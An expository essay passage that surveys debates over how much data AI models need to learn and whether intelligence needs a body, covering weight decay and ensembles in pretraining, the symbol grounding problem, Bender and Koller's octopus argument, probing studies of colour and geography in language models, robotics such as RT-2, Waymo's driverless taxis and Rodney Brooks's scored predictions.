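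Developers now have a practical reason to want models that learn from less text. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computation that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. The obvious response is to reuse the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises research which found that repeating text for up to four passes was almost as good as training on new text, but that the gains shrank quickly after that.

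Kim and colleagues tested how far unlimited computation could go. They trained models on 200 million tokens, about 150 million words, which is close to the BabyLM limit. With the usual settings, too many passes or too many parameters made the models worse at predicting new text, because they memorised the old. Two changes helped:

- **Stronger weight decay.** Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, which makes it harder to memorise individual sentences. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.
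- **Ensembles.** Several networks train separately from different random starting weights, and the system averages their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters already beat the floor for a single network of any size.

Combined with larger networks, these changes gave a result that the usual method would have needed an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match. The estimate extrapolates to infinitely many, infinitely large networks, but much of the gain is available in practice. A single network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When the team trained an existing model further on mathematics, an ensemble using 4 billion tokens beat the standard method using 73 billion.

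A fivefold saving is valuable to a company that is running out of text, and it shows that models needed so much data partly because their training methods were designed to save computation. But the saving is small compared with the gap between models and children. A model that now needs 20 trillion tokens would still need about 4 trillion, some 30,000 times the number of words a child learns from. The paper tested only small models, so the saving for a model that large is a forecast.

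### Training from scratch and learning afterwards

Critics were wrong about how many examples a trained network would need to learn something new. Networks stopped needing thousands of examples of each new thing with GPT-3, though there are exceptions, such as skills that people develop over months on a job. A current model can learn a word from one definition, a format from two or three examples, and the rules of a game within one session. Scaling up prediction training produced the first two abilities, but learning games also required reinforcement learning and a way to keep notes.

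They have been right so far about the data needed to train a network from scratch. No network has reached an adult's command of language, let alone an adult's general ability, from the number of words a child hears. The two kinds of efficiency are connected. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the attention patterns behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times a child's 100 million words. These patterns find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. BabyLM models, trained on far less text, did not develop robust in-context learning. A network can thus learn "schmister" from one sentence, as a seven-year-old can, but only after reading more words than any child has heard.

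Some defenders of scaling reply that evolution trained the child in advance, so the fair comparison is between hundreds of millions of years of evolution and one training run. Evolution surely supplied something, since a kitten raised in the same house does not learn to talk. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. It could hold a good design for a learner and some basic expectations about objects and people, which is what Lake's team thought children start with, but it is far too small to hold the contents of a trained language model, and it contains no knowledge of English. Evolution is therefore weak evidence that children have as much data as language models, and better evidence that more efficient learning methods exist.

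Whether inefficient training matters depends on what one wants from AI. It counts heavily against today's models under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not at all under the surveys' definitions of high-level machine intelligence. Developers can also train a model once and copy it for a billion users, whereas each child has to learn language individually.

The shortage is most serious for languages that have never had large amounts of text. BabyBabelLM, the collection behind the challenge's new multilingual track, covers 45 languages but has only about a million words for some of them, less than a child hears in a year. A language model has to rely on what it has learned from other languages, whereas a child can learn such a language by living among its speakers.

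## Whether intelligence needs a body

Children learn their first language while handling objects and interacting with the people who talk to them, whereas GPT-3 learned only from text. Some researchers thought that no amount of text could make up for the lack of such experience. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 34.9% of respondents had picked systems with a body as a promising approach.

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean that no person or machine can understand language without perceiving the world and acting in it, or they may mean that a machine cannot learn physical skills, such as folding a shirt, from text and images alone. These claims need separate evidence. A chatbot might understand the word "shirt" without being able to fold a shirt, so a robot's clumsiness doesn't show that chatbots lack understanding.

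### Symbols and robots

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that he compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown words. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perceptions. He was writing about programs that manipulated symbols by rules, but the argument seems to apply equally to a model that learns from text.

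At about the same time, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that AI should master moving around in the real world before attempting abstract reasoning, because the abilities had evolved in that order. Most AI programs reasoned about a symbolic description of the world. Brooks built robots that had no such description and reacted directly to their sensors, using simple behaviours that ran in parallel, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles.

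In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats a distinction he drew in 1991 between being situated and being embodied. A situated robot deals with the here and now instead of abstract descriptions. An embodied robot has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses. A robot face that holds a conversation is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that moves its limbs to stop spinning after someone throws it into the air is embodied, but it is not situated if its only sensor measures its own motion.

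### Learning from more than text

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, applied the grounding argument to language models in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), a month before GPT-3. They described five "world scopes" that a system might learn from, and illustrated the first four by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

| World scope | Source of learning | What the system might know |
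|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A limited collection of text | All three are things one can hold |
| Internet | Text from the whole web | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| Perception | Pictures, video and sound as well | How easily each one squashes |
| Embodiment | Its own actions as well | An orange handles like a baseball, but peels and squashes like a banana |
| Social | Dealing with people as well | – |

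Bisk's group had argued that scaling was bringing diminishing returns, but GPT-3's results on the LAMBADA test weakened that argument. The group then updated its paper to say that GPT-3 had gained 8 points and still left a quarter of the test unsolved, though those figures reflected only its zero-shot result.

Bisk and colleagues also expected that even a system trained on endless video would probably fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. ChatGPT could handle questions like this in 2022, when it took in only text. People have written enough about plates, weight and flight for a model to answer without ever having thrown a plate. Bisk and colleagues were right, however, that developers would move beyond text, and the leading models now learn from images too.

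### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a stronger claim that July. They argued that a system which learns only from linguistic form, meaning the marks or sounds themselves, cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish to have a certain window open. They concluded that a language model has no way to learn this relation because it is trained only on the expressions.

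In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. The story then has three stages:

1. A makes small talk. The octopus copes, because B's replies to such messages follow familiar patterns.
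2. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!"
3. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, and one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals" five times and never got eight. They argued that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but this forecast failed almost at once. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that Gwern found GPT-3 got their arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

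The essay replies that the examples were illustrations, not tests. Bender and Koller claimed that a sufficiently sensitive test would eventually expose the octopus, and passing any one test cannot refute that. They did say it would seem to contradict them if a system trained on separate texts in each language translated as well as one trained on translated pairs. But they added that such a system might only show that good translation does not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, the argument no longer yields any predictions about what language models can do.

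One step in the argument is also weak because it assumes that the octopus could not learn general rules. Bender and Koller thought it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a model that proves open conjectures has done more than memorise replies.

People who thought intelligence needs a body also had evidence from children. Dutch children who watch German television do not learn German from it, and babies learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they hear them from a person in the room but not from a recording. These findings show how children learn, but GPT-3 became fluent from text alone, which no child could do, so machines evidently don't have to learn the same way.

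The argument holds up better as a point about training data. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other evidence, such as photographs. Even a collection of computer code, they said, might provide such evidence, because it includes tests that pair a program's inputs with the right outputs. Today's leading models learn from images, human feedback and the results of running code, so the argument no longer applies to them directly.

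### Replies about meaning

Many of the replies dispute what meaning is. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that a word's meaning does not depend only on the object it refers to. "Unicorn", for example, means something although there are no unicorns. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether a text-only model's words have meaning depends on the theory of meaning. They have none if meaning is only reference, but may have some if it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, which is how "the morning star" differs from "the evening star" although both refer to Venus.

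*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a model's words may refer to things because of where the words came from. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because the word came down to them from people who could. A model gets its words from the same people, even if it cannot grasp that history.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a language model cannot by itself carry out instructions in the world, but argues that it could in principle master language as well as a person does. That distinction is right, because the real disadvantage of the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is that it cannot build the catapult.

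### Colours and maps from text

Other researchers measured how much of the physical world a model can recover from text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the idea behind these experiments, which is that a model may represent things in the world, and not only text, if its representations of words are related to each other as those things are.

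*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how similar 18 colour words were inside three text-only models with how similar the colours look to people. When the words appeared in simple sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with human vision. At that correlation, BERT's ranking of which of two pairs of colours is more alike would match human vision about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

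Abdou's team could also predict a colour's position in a standard colour space from a model's representations of its names. BERT's best score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than with shuffled colours. But predictions from simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the structure therefore lies in which words people use together, and finding it takes little learning.

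The results for geography are more impressive. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 91% of the variation in position for the largest model and 88% for the smallest. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the figure for the largest model was only 36%.

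The model might have stored only each place's country, leaving the formula to learn where the countries are. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the formula. The error for places in the omitted country more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The formula still placed them in the right direction but not at the right location, which is weak evidence that the model had its own map.

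*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that one can match a language model's representations of words with those of an image model closely enough to find the right visual concept. Text therefore preserves much of the world's structure, because the people who wrote it could see. None of this shows that a model knows what red looks like, but very few of the tasks people give language models require that knowledge.

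### Moravec's paradox

The evidence on physical skill favours the critics much more. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them effortlessly and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard.

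Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master laundry and LEGO decades before advanced mathematics. Instead, AI has since helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026, that he still knew of no laboratory robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps.

LeCun also argues that no robot matches a house cat. A cat can judge a jump onto a narrow shelf without language, so physical skill does not depend on language, and AI's progress in language has not given robots that skill. But the comparison does not explain why robots are behind. One possible reason is evolution, and another is a lack of data, because people have put trillions of words online but hardly any record of the forces in their fingers. If data is the main problem, robots could improve quickly once someone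 collects it.

### From instructions to movements

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows what language models can contribute to robots. Its developers started with a model that had learned from web text and images and could answer questions about pictures, then trained it further on about 130,000 recordings of robots carrying out instructions.

RT-2 represents each movement as eight whole numbers: one for whether to stop, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each range of movement into 256 steps, so over a range of 20 centimetres a step would be about 0.8 millimetres. The model predicts these numbers the way it predicts words. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats up to a few times a second.

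With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Most of this success came from the web training. A version with 5 billion parameters succeeded 44% of the time with web training and 9% when trained from scratch on robot data. But RT-2 did not learn new movements from the web. It could move a can to a photograph of a named celebrity, a task that no robot recording had shown, but only with the kinds of pushing and grasping in those recordings.

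RT-2 thus learned what to pick up from text and images, and learned the movements from robot data. V-JEPA 2 also needed some robot video. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though not reliably.

Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. People can grasp an object they cannot see because they feel it, and they use their elbows, hips and bellies to carry several parcels at once. Training robots mainly on camera images leaves out the forces involved and, in his view, treats a robot like a character in a video game. Suction cups, the one kind of gripper that has improved a lot since 2018, are evidence for his view. A suction cup bends to fit what it picks up, so the software only has to choose where to place it, and a camera is enough for that.

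In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid robots had not yet done any practical work. He said they grasped objects slowly, could not get up after a fall, and relied on a person to control their hands remotely at live demonstrations. He has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he also quotes the heads of humanoid companies, several of whom said much the same about their own products.

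### Driverless cars

Driving is a simpler physical task. A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while Brooks counts around 80 joints in a humanoid robot. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran driverless taxis in five US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

The cars still depend on remote human help. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals by treating them as four-way stops. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. The previous month, a Waymo that could steer perfectly well did not understand that a truck was unloading a long pallet, and Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to keep it from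 squeezing past.

### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many give the earliest year in which something could happen. The table shows seven, with his own verdicts from his two 2026 reviews.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo looks like this, eight years early, but has human helpers |
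| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Right, called early |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | None yet |
| A robot in use that carries parcels from a vehicle into a house | 2028 or later | Right, called early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 or later | Right, called early |
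| A chatbot in use that keeps long-term context and avoids repeating itself | 2025 | Too optimistic |

Slow progress cannot disprove a prediction that something will not happen before a certain year, so a cautious forecaster will usually score well. Still, Brooks did better than the industry. He lists twenty predictions about driverless cars, mostly made by executives in 2017 or earlier. By his count, none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

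Whether Brooks is right about driverless taxis depends on whether cars that get remote help count as driverless. Brooks says Waymo's cars are believed to need help every few miles, but the company does not publish a figure. Critics object that under his definition even one request in a thousand miles would disqualify a car. In the summer of 2026 he allowed remote helpers in his forecast about 50 cities. If he did the same for the 2032 forecast, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo does not always stop where passengers want.

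Brooks's verdict on his "next big thing" prediction is harder to accept. In an interview with Martin Ford that Luckbox published, he said that in ten years "the hot thing will not be deep learning". He now counts language models as the new thing, and notes that he correctly said the key research would already be in print. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be hybrid systems. He was right about when something big would arrive, but wrong that it would not be deep learning. Brooks himself describes language models as built on the same kind of networks with many more layers.
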